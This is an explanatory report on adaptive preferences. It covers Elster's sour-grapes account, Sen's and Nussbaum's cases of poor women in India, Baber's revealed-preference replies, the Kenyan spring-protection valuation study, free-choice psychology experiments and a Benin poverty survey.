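# Adaptive preferences and who can judge what a person really wants

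## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds at least partly because the alternatives are out of reach, or because she believes they are. The usual illustration is the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who judges policies by how far people get what they want. If hardship leads people to stop wanting much of what they lack, a policy that keeps them poor can score well on that measure.

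Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named the phenomenon in *Sour grapes*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare, understood here as the satisfaction of wants. Suppose someone shuts the fox in the fable out of the vineyard. The utilitarian counts no loss, since the fox thought the grapes were sour anyway. But he thought so only because he was convinced he would never get them, and it is hard to justify excluding him by citing an indifference that the exclusion caused.

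### The fox's change of mind

In Elster's account, adaptive preferences begin with the discomfort of wanting many things one cannot have. People can relieve it by getting those things or by ceasing to want them. When they can't get them, they may stop wanting them without noticing the change. Elster draws here on the psychologist Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the unease that comes from clashing attitudes. Something closer to a drive than to a desire makes the fox stop wanting grapes, without any decision on his part. Because no one controls this process, it tends to go too far, and people end up wanting less than they could have got.

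The fable is a slightly awkward example of this. In La Fontaine's French version, which heads the chapter on the subject in Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, the fox says that the grapes are too green. His belief about the grapes is false, but if he still likes ripe grapes, his tastes have not changed. Elster calls this wishful thinking or rationalisation, and distinguishes it from adaptation. An employee who misses a promotion and tells himself that his superiors fear his ability has misread his situation. If he concludes that the top job was never worth having, his preference has changed.

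Learning also changes preferences, but Elster doesn't want to count those changes as adaptive. He takes up Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but comes to prefer it once there. The labourer may have learned what city life is like, or he may merely have got used to it. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back. A preference based on experience should survive the return, while an adapted one should change again with his surroundings. Elster admits that this test is rough, because addiction is sometimes irreversible too and isn't a form of learning.

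Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A person who plans her character sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets about wanting something else. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. The outcome can also differ from that of adaptive preference formation. Elster imagines a man in a less than perfect marriage. He may dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, like the fox who called the grapes sour, or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster thinks the second course leaves him better off, because raising his opinion of what he has adds satisfaction, while running down what he lacks only removes a pain.

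Classifying two further cases requires knowing what caused the preference. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They limit their options because of what they want, so the limits do not explain the want. In the second case, rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can produce this contentment on purpose. The subjects adapt because they find frustration unbearable, and the benefit to the rulers is a by-product.

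Resignation is harder to classify. Elster's essay mentions "habituation and resignation" together as forms of adaptive change. But in ordinary speech, a resigned person may have given up only hope, not the desire itself. She would still take the grapes if someone lowered the branch. In his Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) finds nothing perplexing in a person who still values something she has learnt to be happy without. By Elster's definition, her preference has not adapted, because she still has it. He even treats wanting more than is possible as a sign that a person's possibilities did not shape her wants. The resigned woman and the adapted one may both ask for nothing, and an observer who hears only their requests cannot tell them apart.

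Can anything be read off the preferences themselves? Elster offers two tests. If a person wants to do something, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have produced the want. His other test compares her rankings under two different option sets, an option set being the alternatives that she can in fact choose among. Write x P₁ y for "she strictly prefers x to y when her option set is S₁", and P₂ for the same relation under S₂. Elster's condition is that for no pair of alternatives should it be the case that

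x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster suggests, "quite tentatively", that when a person's options change, a preference may fade into indifference or indifference may become a preference, but a strict ranking should not reverse. The fox who has given up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. In Elster's darker example, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. Such a reversal is only a warning sign, because learning can also reverse a ranking and a preference can adapt without any reversal. In general, Elster says, one has to look at how the want came about.

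### People who have come to terms with little

Sen came to the same phenomenon through the measurement of poverty. In his lectures, he asks what makes a standard of living high, and whether the answer is "utility", the economist's word for welfare. Economists have used the word to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or whatever a person's choices maximise. To challenge the first meaning, Sen describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen grants that the man's happiness is worth something, but denies that it can be the whole measure of his standard of living, because he remains severely deprived even if he no longer minds.

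Sen's argument about desire goes further because it concerns fairness between people. How strongly someone desires a thing depends partly on her hopes of getting it. People whom society has treated well desire things confidently, while "the defeated and the downtrodden come to lack the courage" to do the same. If an official handed out help in proportion to the strength of people's desires, she would send it to the confident, and the longer a group had gone without, the less it would receive. The economist Lionel Robbins had doubted that anyone could compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen objects that even if the comparison is possible, it may give a distorted picture of who is badly off. He allows that desires are evidence of what people value, but they are weaker evidence where people have learnt not to hope.

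The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) illustrates this argument with two poor working women whom she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in a marriage in which her husband beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also "a part of women's lot in life" that came with depending on men and leaving her own family for a husband's home (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). According to Nussbaum, Vasanti did not have the idea at the time that he was violating her rights. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did the housework. She did not protest about either arrangement and does not seem to have thought them wrong.

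Neither woman is much like the fox, who wanted the grapes, failed to reach them and then stopped wanting them. Nussbaum does not report that Jayamma once wanted equal pay and later talked herself out of it, and Jayamma may never have wanted it. Vasanti still minded being hit. Her view of what a wife could expect had settled, but it is not obvious that such a view is a preference.

### One term for several things

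Scholars have stretched the term to cover all of these cases. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster uses it to describe a psychological process, without implying anything about what is good for the person. Sen and Nussbaum are interested in lifelong habits, which need not begin with a thwarted desire. The philosopher Ann Cudd writes of "deformed desires", where oppressed people come to want the things that oppress them. Nussbaum measures adaptive preferences against a list of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something valuable, and Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences partly by their conflict with a person's basic flourishing.

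These authors disagree about whether the person must be unaware of the change. They also disagree about what causes it. It may be a real lack of options, as at the kiln if no better-paid work was available. In other cases the option exists, but the person does not know about it or does not think it is meant for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Paul Benson the example of a successful college student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a great deal of time and money chasing it. She has absorbed a standard, though nobody has barred her from an easier life. If this counts as an adaptive preference, the term no longer has much to do with which options are feasible.

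From here on, this report uses the term broadly, though not as broadly as that. A preference is adaptive if the person has it at least partly because the alternatives are out of reach, or because she believes they are. This includes the fox, Jayamma if she accepted her wage because she saw no prospect of another, and the Stoic who trims his desires on purpose, whom Elster would leave out. It excludes the student unless she thinks she has no other way to be accepted. The definition does not imply that an adaptive preference is irrational, bad for the person, or any less her own. Writers who build one of these claims into the definition are assuming something they need to argue for.

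### Choosing, preferring, desiring and being better off

Part of the confusion about such cases comes from using "what she wants" to mean what she chooses, what she prefers, what she desires or what would make her better off. A choice is an act, limited to the options available. A woman who stays with a violent husband has chosen to stay, perhaps over destitution. A preference is a ranking, which can include options she doesn't have, so she may rank a safe home of her own above both. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference, but her choices can't directly show how she ranks options she never had. A desire also has a strength, which, as Sen pointed out, varies with hope. Being better off concerns her well-being, or how well her life goes for her.

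Any of these can differ from the others. Sen notes that people choose things for the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great-aunt, with their own well-being secondary. He also argues that a person can desire something without valuing it, and that "because I desire it" does not explain why they value it.

Contentment can also change while preferences stand still. Sen makes the point with a person whose tastes stay fixed from one period to the next while she gets less satisfaction from everything. Reversing his example gives a case of adaptation. Let a be a comfortable life and b a poor one, and let U₁ and U₂ be the satisfaction that a woman gets from each life before and after years of hardship. Suppose that

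U₂(a) > U₂(b) > U₁(a) > U₁(b).

Suppose a woman began with life a and now has life b. She is more satisfied with b now than she was with a then (U₂(b) > U₁(a)), but she ranked a above b then, still does, and would readily go back. Her contentment has adapted without changing her preference. Researchers would miss this if they only surveyed her life satisfaction, but they could find it by asking which life she would rather have.

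### Four claims that need separate arguments

Someone who calls Jayamma's acceptance of her wage an adaptive preference usually means to say more than that it has a certain cause. At least four claims tend to travel together:

1. With better options, she would want more than she now does.
2. Her present preference therefore counts for less, as a guide to her well-being or to what others owe her.
3. People other than Jayamma can know this.
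4. They may act on it.

Almost anyone would want more if more were within reach, so predicting that a person would want more does not by itself discredit what she wants now. A contented schoolteacher who moved among yacht owners might come to want a yacht, but that hardly makes her present contentment suspect. Elster thinks that release from adaptation can be worth a good deal of frustration, yet he grants that past some point the pursuit of material goods stops being a liberation and becomes enslavement to "addictive preferences".

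Even if Vasanti's preference does deserve less weight, an outsider may be unable to establish that in her particular case. Direct evidence of how a want arose is usually unavailable, as Elster concedes, and the indirect signs mislead. Robeyns reports three mistakes that Khader warns against. An observer may attribute a woman's choice to her psychology when she really lacks options. He may overlook that she is accepting one loss to protect something that matters more to her. Or he may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class. An observer could make either of the first two mistakes about why Vasanti stayed, since a wife with no income and nowhere to go might stay while wanting very much to leave.

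Knowing what a person really wants does not by itself give anyone permission to override her choice. A sister may be sure, and may be right, that a woman would be glad a year later to have left her husband, but whether the sister may remove her by force is a further question. Interfering with a person's choice without her consent and for her own good is paternalism, and the case against it does not depend on the interferer being mistaken. The sister could also act without interfering, by offering a loan or a room. She does not need to be sure she is right to do that, because the decision stays with the woman.

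Not every reason to act has to depend on the first three claims. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams raise the possibility that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, and that a fair deal can matter for a person who does not specifically want one. If so, the case for paying women at the kiln the same as men can rest on fairness, and nobody needs to find out first what Jayamma would have wanted in a different life.

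## What can a person's choices show about what she wants?

A researcher who wants to know what Jayamma would have wanted in a different life could ask her, but she may have learnt not to hope for much. Economists have usually preferred to watch what people choose. Choices also matter in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), where the philosopher H. E. Baber replies to Nussbaum that women like Jayamma took the best option they had and would have taken a better one.

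### Testing choices for consistency

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without looking into their minds. Economists had explained purchases by utility, which nobody could observe. According to Keita (2012), in *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*, Samuelson wanted to remove the last traces of utility from economic theory. As the economist Nuno Martins explains, researchers using Samuelson's approach observe choices, check them against certain axioms and infer the preferences that would fit, rather than assuming preferences and deriving choices from them.

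Suppose a shopper buys a basket of goods x when she could have afforded another basket y. Economists say that she has revealed a preference for x over y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she doesn't then buy y on some other occasion when she could have afforded x. Let p be the prices when she buys x and q the prices when she buys y, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. For two different baskets, the axiom is:

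if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

Suppose a woman spends 10 coins a week on rice and lentils. In week 1, rice costs 1 coin a kilo and lentils cost 2, and she buys 6 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils. In week 2 the prices swap, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 6 of lentils. Each basket would have cost 14 coins at the other week's prices, so she never chose one basket when she could have afforded the other, and her choices are consistent.

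Suppose a kilo of rice costs 1 coin and a kilo of lentils costs 2 in week 1, and the prices are swapped in week 2. A person buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils in week 1, then 4 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils in week 2. She spends 10 coins each week, though the basket she chose in the other week would have cost only 8. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. She may be confused, or her tastes may have changed between the weeks.

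The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, and so it misses some circles. Suppose the woman has 2 coins a week and buys one kilo of one food, at these prices:

| Week | Rice | Lentils | Fish | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | rice |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | lentils |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | fish |

In week 1 she chooses rice when she could afford lentils. In week 2 she chooses lentils over fish, and in week 3 fish over rice. These choices form a cycle, even though no two of them conflict. Each week, the food that would have produced a contradiction costs 3 coins, which is more than she can spend.

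The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules this out. If a chain of purchases leads from x to y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less. She may buy y when x costs the same, since she may be indifferent between them. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes this test exactly when some utility function that rises with every good would make each purchase the best she could afford. If her purchases pass, she behaves as if she had a stable ranking and followed it.

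Passing the consistency test does not show which ranking a person has. The woman who passed with rice and lentils never got to choose between her two baskets, so she may prefer either. People with few options also have few chances to contradict themselves. Someone who can afford only one basket each week will pass no matter what she wants, so an economist will learn almost nothing about her preferences from the result.

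### Why go by choices at all?

The economist John Harsanyi made a well-known moral case for deferring to people's wants, based on what he called the principle of preference autonomy. In judging what is good or bad for someone, he wrote in 1977, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (quoted by Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). By this principle, if a woman would rather spend her money on her sister's wedding than on a new roof, an official who thinks roofs are more important has no standing to say that the roof is better for her.

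In Heathwood's account, the early welfare economist A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of mind. He used money because he wanted something he could measure, but it could measure those states only indirectly, through people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated welfare as the satisfaction of preferences.

Harsanyi's principle is about what a person wants, and her choices are at best evidence of that. Harsanyi thought this evidence was imperfect, and he gave priority to what he called a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. So someone who accepts the principle still needs a reason to look at people's choices rather than ask them what they want.

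The usual reason for trusting choices over statements is that a choice requires giving something up. A woman can tell an interviewer that she would walk an extra half hour for clean water and lose nothing if it isn't true, but to walk it she has to give up the half hour. Answers can also be hard to interpret. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) discusses surveys that asked women whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in various situations. In Nigeria, the share who said yes fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suspects that many who said yes were reporting what local custom allows, without approving of it, let alone wanting it for themselves. She thinks education and contact with other ways of life helped women see the difference between what custom allows and what they themselves approve of. Interviewers could have asked a better question,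 but a woman who leaves a violent husband shows something about what she wants that no questionnaire is likely to reveal.

### Taking the best of a bad lot

Vasanti did leave. For years she had believed that without her husband she would be on the street, and Baber reconstructs her ranking like this:

1. a home and basic necessities, without beatings
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
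3. neither home nor necessities, without beatings

She stayed while she thought that only the second and third options were open to her. Then her own family took her back, against custom, and she chose the first. Her beliefs about her options changed, but nothing suggests that her ranking of them did.

Baber reads Jayamma's case in the same way. Jayamma would readily take a better job, but she sees what happens to other women in her position and concludes that she won't get one. Being angry about it would only add to her troubles. In Baber's reconstruction, she ranks a better job first, working at the kiln without frustration second, and working there with frustration last, and she has the best of these that she can get.

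Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government "consciousness-raising" programme arrived. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged entrenched preferences. Baber thinks the women learned from it that they could get these things. She finds it hard to believe that the women, if asked beforehand, would have said they liked dirty water and enjoyed being malnourished.

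A choice made under pressure can go against nearly everything a person values. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* opens with a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows that child marriage is harmful and does not think it good for the girl to marry so young. But she cannot feed the girl, and she expects a man with a steady income to keep her alive. Her choice shows that she would rather have her daughter married than starving. It does not show that she favours child marriage, because she chose it only when she could not feed her daughter.

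Baber's argument relies on defining a preference for x over y as a disposition to choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A person can have such a preference without craving x, and she may even be wrong about her own preferences or prefer something she has never heard of. By this definition the fox never stopped preferring grapes, because he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Elster would say his desire went away and came back. Baber and Elster could agree on everything the fox did and felt, and still disagree about whether to call it a change of preference.

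Baber still accepts that some people's preferences do adapt. Her example is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which hostages became attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages did not take the chance to escape, and some defended their captors after they were free. Baber concludes that their preferences had changed, but thinks such cases are rare among poor women.

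Baber's argument is convincing about Vasanti, who took the better option when she had it. It is weaker for Jayamma, because Baber does not report that anyone ever offered her a better job. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thoughts "highly speculative", but her own ranking for Jayamma is also a guess, though a sensible one. The villagers fall somewhere in between. They did ask for more, but only after a programme that may have changed their values as well as their information. Baber points out that Nussbaum describes no change of values, but Nussbaum may not have asked about one.

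### The kiln, the home and the factory

Suppose a woman can work at a brick kiln or do housework at home, and she chooses the housework. Her husband says that she likes being at home. A labour organiser says that she wants a job, just not that one. The husband attributes to her the ranking

home ≻ factory ≻ kiln,

where ≻ means "is better, in her eyes, than". The organiser attributes to her

factory ≻ home ≻ kiln.

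Both rankings put home above the kiln, so both predict what she did. They would still do so if she faced the same choice every morning for twenty years. She would never contradict herself, so testing her choices for consistency would not show which ranking is hers. Engineers face the same difficulty in reward inference, where they try to estimate a numerical function for what a person values from her behaviour.

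Someone has to offer her factory work. If she takes it, the husband was wrong, and if she turns it down, the organiser was wrong, though the husband may still not be quite right. She may like the factory even less than the kiln, perhaps because she has heard how the foremen behave. To find that out, someone would have to ask her to choose between the factory and the kiln without home as an option, which would be an unpleasant experiment. Researchers have run kinder field experiments, which widen people's options to see what they choose.

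The observer also has to be right about what is being offered. Baber points out that people choose among bundles of things they want and things they don't. She likes money but turns down summer teaching because it means more work. If the factory job involves a two-hour bus ride and would infuriate her husband, the woman who declines it may still want factory work very much.

If she accepts the factory job, she prefers it now. Baber would add that she preferred it all along, since she was always disposed to take it. But she might have given up on paid work years ago and begun to want it again only when the recruiter came. Either explanation supports the claim that she would want more if she had better options. To decide whether her earlier preference had adapted, an observer would need to know what she thought and wanted before the offer, and her acceptance doesn't show that.

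### Beliefs, codes and refusals

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen objected to the whole programme of inferring preferences from behaviour. As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* summarises his argument, economists who say that behaviour reveals a preference already assume a state of mind for it to reveal. They then have to find out whether the behaviour does express that state, because the person may be hiding what she wants.

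She may also be following a rule. Sen used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose that each cares only about his own sentence but keeps to a code against informing, so neither confesses. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they cared about something other than their sentences, and no consistency test would reveal the mistake. The same problem arises with a wife who stays because she thinks it is her duty. An observer can say that she prefers doing her duty, but then he is using "prefer" for whatever moves her, and he still doesn't know whether she would like her life to be different.

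Choices also depend on beliefs. If an observer assumed Vasanti knew her family would take her in, he would conclude that she preferred the beatings to living with them. To infer what a person wants from her choice, he has to know what options she thought she had, and those beliefs are no easier to observe than the want itself. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concluded in 2000 that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Baber accepts that shoppers reveal their preferences when they pick a breakfast cereal, because they can see what is on the shelf and will get what they pick. But she denies that people reveal their preferences in larger decisions, such as whether to end a marriage, where they have to weigh what they want against their chances of getting it.

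A person's choices can be consistent even if her preferences are adaptive. Imagine a woman at home who prefers housework to factory work because she learnt as a girl that factories were not for people like her, and lost interest. She will choose as consistently as someone who has tried both, because the axioms of consistent choice concern how choices fit together, whatever caused them.

Suppose she turns down the factory job. She may be used to her days as they are, afraid of the foreman, or afraid of losing her place at home if the job doesn't last. Or she may have thought about it and decided she would rather bring up her children herself. An employer could learn more about her reasons by offering, for instance, a month's trial with childcare and a ride home. If she tries the work and still goes back to the house, fear of the unknown becomes a poor explanation. Habit is harder to rule out,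 because a month may be too short to break it. Asking her why would help, although studying her choices was supposed to replace asking.

Baber argues that people may be slow to take up a new scheme because, having seen nothing improve for years, they reasonably doubt it will work. That is often true. But if we assume that every woman who accepts a job wanted it all along and every woman who refuses lacked information, no choice could count against the theory. Baber's definition needs a limit on what counts as relevant information, set before anyone sees what the woman does.

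### How far would you walk for clean water?

All these difficulties come up in *Spring Cleaning* (2011), a study by Kremer, Leino and colleagues that put a price on what poor households want. It examined a project in rural western Kenya that protected natural springs. People had been dipping their vessels in water that seeped from the ground, so workers sealed the source in concrete and ran the water out through a pipe. A charity, International Child Support, chose at random which springs to protect first, and the researchers followed 184 springs and 1,354 households from 2004 to 2007. Protection cut faecal contamination by 66 per cent at the spring but by only 24 per cent in people's homes, partly because water gets dirty again when people carry and store it. Even so, diarrhoea among young children fell by about a quarter.

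Most households could fetch water from several places. When a spring became cleaner, some of them had to decide whether it was worth a longer walk. Kremer and colleagues asked each household which sources it could use, how far away they were and how many trips it had made to each in the past week. They assumed that on every trip a household picks the source with the highest value of

β·T + Z − C·D + e,

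where T is 1 if the source is protected and 0 if not, D is the walking time there and back, Z covers the source's other qualities, and e stands for everything else that varies from trip to trip, such as the weather. β is what protection is worth to the household, and C is what a minute of walking costs it. Dividing β by C gives the value of protection in minutes. In the simplest version of their model, β was 0.51 and C was 0.145 after a correction for errors in reported walking times, which comes to about three and a half minutes a trip. In a fuller version that let households differ, the average household valued a year of protection at 32.4 eight-hour days of work.

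Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of diarrhoea per household per year, so households were giving up at most 10.1 working days for each case prevented. To estimate the value of a child's life from this, the researchers assumed that deaths from diarrhoea fell in the same proportion as cases, because the study was too small to detect an effect on child deaths. This gave 8,742 working days for each death prevented. To convert days into money, they asked some water collectors how much they would pay for access to a protected spring and how much further they would walk. From the answers, they inferred that a day of the collectors' time was worth about 9 US cents.

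| | Value to households |
|---|---|
| A year of spring protection | $2.96 |
| One case of child diarrhoea prevented | $0.89 |
| One child's death from diarrhoea prevented | $769 |
| One year of healthy life saved | $23.68 |

If households know what the water does for their children, the last three figures are upper bounds, because the households may also have walked for clearer water or an easier place to fill a jug. Health planners commonly consider $100 or $150 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, which is several times what these households seemed willing to pay.

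When the researchers asked people instead of watching them, they got higher numbers. Households' rankings of the sources they could use implied a value of $4.96 a year for protection. Direct questions about what they would pay gave an average of $17.64, but the answers varied with the first price mentioned. People who first heard 500 Kenyan shillings gave answers averaging $23.91, while those who first heard 250 averaged $12.62. This is good evidence that what people say they would pay is an unreliable guide to what they want. But the $769 also depends on what people said, because the value of time used to calculate it, 9 cents a day, came from the same kind of hypothetical question. When Kremer and colleagues valued time at a quarter of the local wage instead, the figure for a child's death rose to $2,715. In working days, which do not depend on that conversion, the value is about 35 years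 of work, which few people would call low for a child's life.

If the value is low all the same, poverty could explain it. A parent with almost nothing has to give up food or school fees to buy safety, and may love her child as much as a rich parent does. Kremer and colleagues favour this reading, citing a model by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones in which the value of a year of life rises roughly with the square of consumption. Applied to the study area, the model gives a value of a life between $477 and $1,603, a range that includes $769. The figure is therefore what one would expect if poverty were the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

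Parents may not have known how much the cleaner water helped. They knew that protected springs were a good type of source, and 92 per cent rated them clean. But their ratings of particular sources were only weakly correlated with the bacteria in the water (0.12). The researchers note that a parent whose child has four bouts of diarrhoea in a year instead of five may well not notice. However, households with an extra year's experience of a protected spring valued it no more than other households did, and people who knew that dirty water causes diarrhoea were no more likely to choose one. A year may not be long enough to learn from, but these results support the idea that parents were unaware of the benefit less than one might expect.

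Adaptation is another possibility, which Kremer and colleagues do not test. About a fifth of the young children in the study had had diarrhoea in the week before the first survey. Parents who have always lived with this may have come to see it as part of childhood and no longer much want to prevent it. Or they may have had better uses for their time. Households with more children under three minded extra walking more, and were slightly less willing to walk for protected water. It would be wrong to conclude that they cared less about their children, because someone has to carry the baby or find a person to watch it, and a mother may reasonably think that her toddlers need her at home more than they need cleaner water.

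Some of these readings lead to different predictions. If poverty keeps households from walking further or paying more, they should do so as their incomes rise. If the reason is ignorance, they should respond when someone shows them the test results for their own spring. But if a household has more money, knows the results and still walks no further, it may have adapted to sick children or decided what matters more to it, and the distance it walks can't show which.

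## Do people in harsh conditions want less, and do they want more when options widen?

If Jayamma has adapted to her low wage, we would expect her to want more than she does now once she has better options. Baber also expects her to ask for more in that case, so a study has to show as well that people wanted less before and hadn't merely stopped expecting more.

Psychologists have an advantage in studying this question because they can control what people get and what they have to give up. But their experiments involve art prints and test scores rather than wages and marriages.

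### Do people come to like what they chose?

Elster attributed the fox's change of mind to cognitive dissonance. Psychologists have tested that idea with "free-choice" experiments since Brehm ran the first one in 1956. A participant ranks perhaps fifteen items by how much she likes them. She then chooses between two she ranked close together, such as the seventh and the ninth, and ranks all fifteen again. The item she chose usually rises and the one she rejected falls. Psychologists call the total movement the spread. For fifty years they took it as evidence that choosing makes people like the chosen item more and the rejected one less.

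Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A ranking measures what someone likes imperfectly, and her choice gives more information about it. Suppose 100 people each rank a Monet two places above a Chagall. Half of them actually like the Monet better, by four places, and the other half like the two prints equally but ranked the Monet higher by chance. Everyone who prefers the Monet chooses it, while the others in effect toss a coin, so 25 choose the Monet and 25 the Chagall.

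All 100 then rank the prints again, and this time the rankings match their tastes. Among the 75 who chose the Monet, 50 widen the gap by two places and 25 close it by two, for a net spread of 50 places. The 25 who chose the Chagall also close the gap by two places, but for them this counts as a rise for the chosen print, which adds another 50. The average spread is one place per person, though nobody's taste has changed.

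A control group that ranks twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Researchers usually dropped participants who chose the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter of the total. They couldn't drop the matching people from the control group, because no one in that group had made a choice.

Chen and Risen solved it by having some people choose late. In their first experiment, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen postcard-sized prints. Half chose between their seventh and ninth prints before ranking everything again, and half chose afterwards. The average spread was 2.20 places among early choosers and 1.75 among late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 100 students, made the choice matter more by letting students know they would get only the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for early choosers and 0.94 for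 late ones. If choosing had no effect, a gap that large would turn up about 6 per cent of the time.

Earlier researchers had found spread even in people with amnesia, and had concluded that dissonance can work in someone who doesn't remember choosing. But the late choosers in Chicago also showed spread before they had made their choice, so the spread in people with amnesia may not have come from dissonance.

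Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical result behind the objection is wrong as stated, though a narrower version holds. They also pointed out that spread appears when people choose without seeing the items, and such a choice can't reveal anyone's taste. Other psychologists redesigned their experiments to remove the bias. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 of these corrected studies, with 2,191 participants. Choosing changed how much people liked the items by about 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the researchers found no sign that selective publication explained the result.

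Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, got a different result with real money. They offered people in Britain a choice between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly set to be plainly better or plainly worse, so nearly everyone should accept or reject the lottery as the researchers intended. When participants later chose between that lottery and a new one, those who had accepted it earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it. This doesn't contradict the pooled result, because someone who turns down a plainly worse lottery has no loss to explain away.

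All this makes Elster's mechanism believable. The free-choice experiments also measure preference rather than hope, because participants rank the prints by how much they like them, whether or not they can have them. But some of the change might come from learning, if a student looks more closely at two prints when she has to choose between them. Jayamma also never turned down a better job for the kiln, and a small shift in how someone ranks a print she could have had is weak evidence about a person who has never had much to choose from.

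### Playing down success after a failure

People also adjust their judgements of things they did not choose. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, found that participants judged a coming political outcome more desirable the more likely it seemed, even though they were not responsible for it.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the fable more directly. Their Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, describes two folk theories: failure might make success look more attractive, like the greener grass next door, or less attractive, like the fox's grapes. They ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, which Pedersen (2020) summarises in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*. In most of them, people did a practice round of a cognitive test, and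 the researchers told them at random that they had done well or badly. Those told they had done badly expected less happiness from a future top score than the other group did. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the real test, both groups were equally happy.

People with a strong drive to achieve were the main exception. They correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. The others seemed to be protecting themselves by denying that the test had much to do with them or their future.

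Sjåstad and his colleagues conclude that what people can get restricts what they want, but their measurements support a slightly narrower claim. They asked people how happy success would make them, and those who had failed underestimated it. This is what Elster called rationalisation, not a change of taste. Those people may also have stopped wanting success for a while, then wanted it again when they got it. The researchers could have tested this by offering a second practice round and seeing who was willing to work for a better score.

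Even the narrower finding suggests that a poor person who says a better job wouldn't make much difference to her may be making the same mistake as the people who had just failed a practice test. But those people had failed a few minutes earlier, at something they had only just taken up. The experiment can't show whether twenty years of failure would deepen the effect or turn it into a real loss of interest.

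### Do the poorest ask for less?

In the early 2000s, the development researcher David Clark published work in which he asked people in a South African village and an urban township what makes a good life. Most gave answers that fitted fairly well with lists of capabilities like Nussbaum's. This is evidence against the idea that poverty stops people from imagining anything better. But a woman can think a good life includes a solid house and still have given up wanting one for herself.

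Much larger surveys have the same weakness. Nandy and Pomati (2014), in *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty*, used a 2006 survey of 17,511 households in Benin, one of the world's poorer countries. Interviewers read out 26 goods and activities and asked one adult per household whether each was essential for a decent standard of living, more or less necessary, or not needed. Researchers using this method count a person as poor if she lacks several things that most people in her country consider necessary, so the public sets the standard instead of experts.

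A majority called 22 of the 26 items essential. Clean water and care in sickness each got 84 per cent, sending children to school 79 and electricity 77. These standards were not very modest. In a country where adults had on average less than three years of schooling, 71 per cent called a radio essential, 59 per cent a television and 51 per cent a yearly holiday.

Nandy and Pomati found that deprived people in Benin were about 10 per cent more likely than others to call an item essential, after allowing for age, sex, wealth and whether they lived in a town. If poor people had learned to want less, they should have been less likely to call the things they lacked essential. The researchers also compared the groups item by item, and deprived people were significantly more likely to call the item essential in 254 of 256 tests. They describe this as strong evidence against adaptation in Benin.

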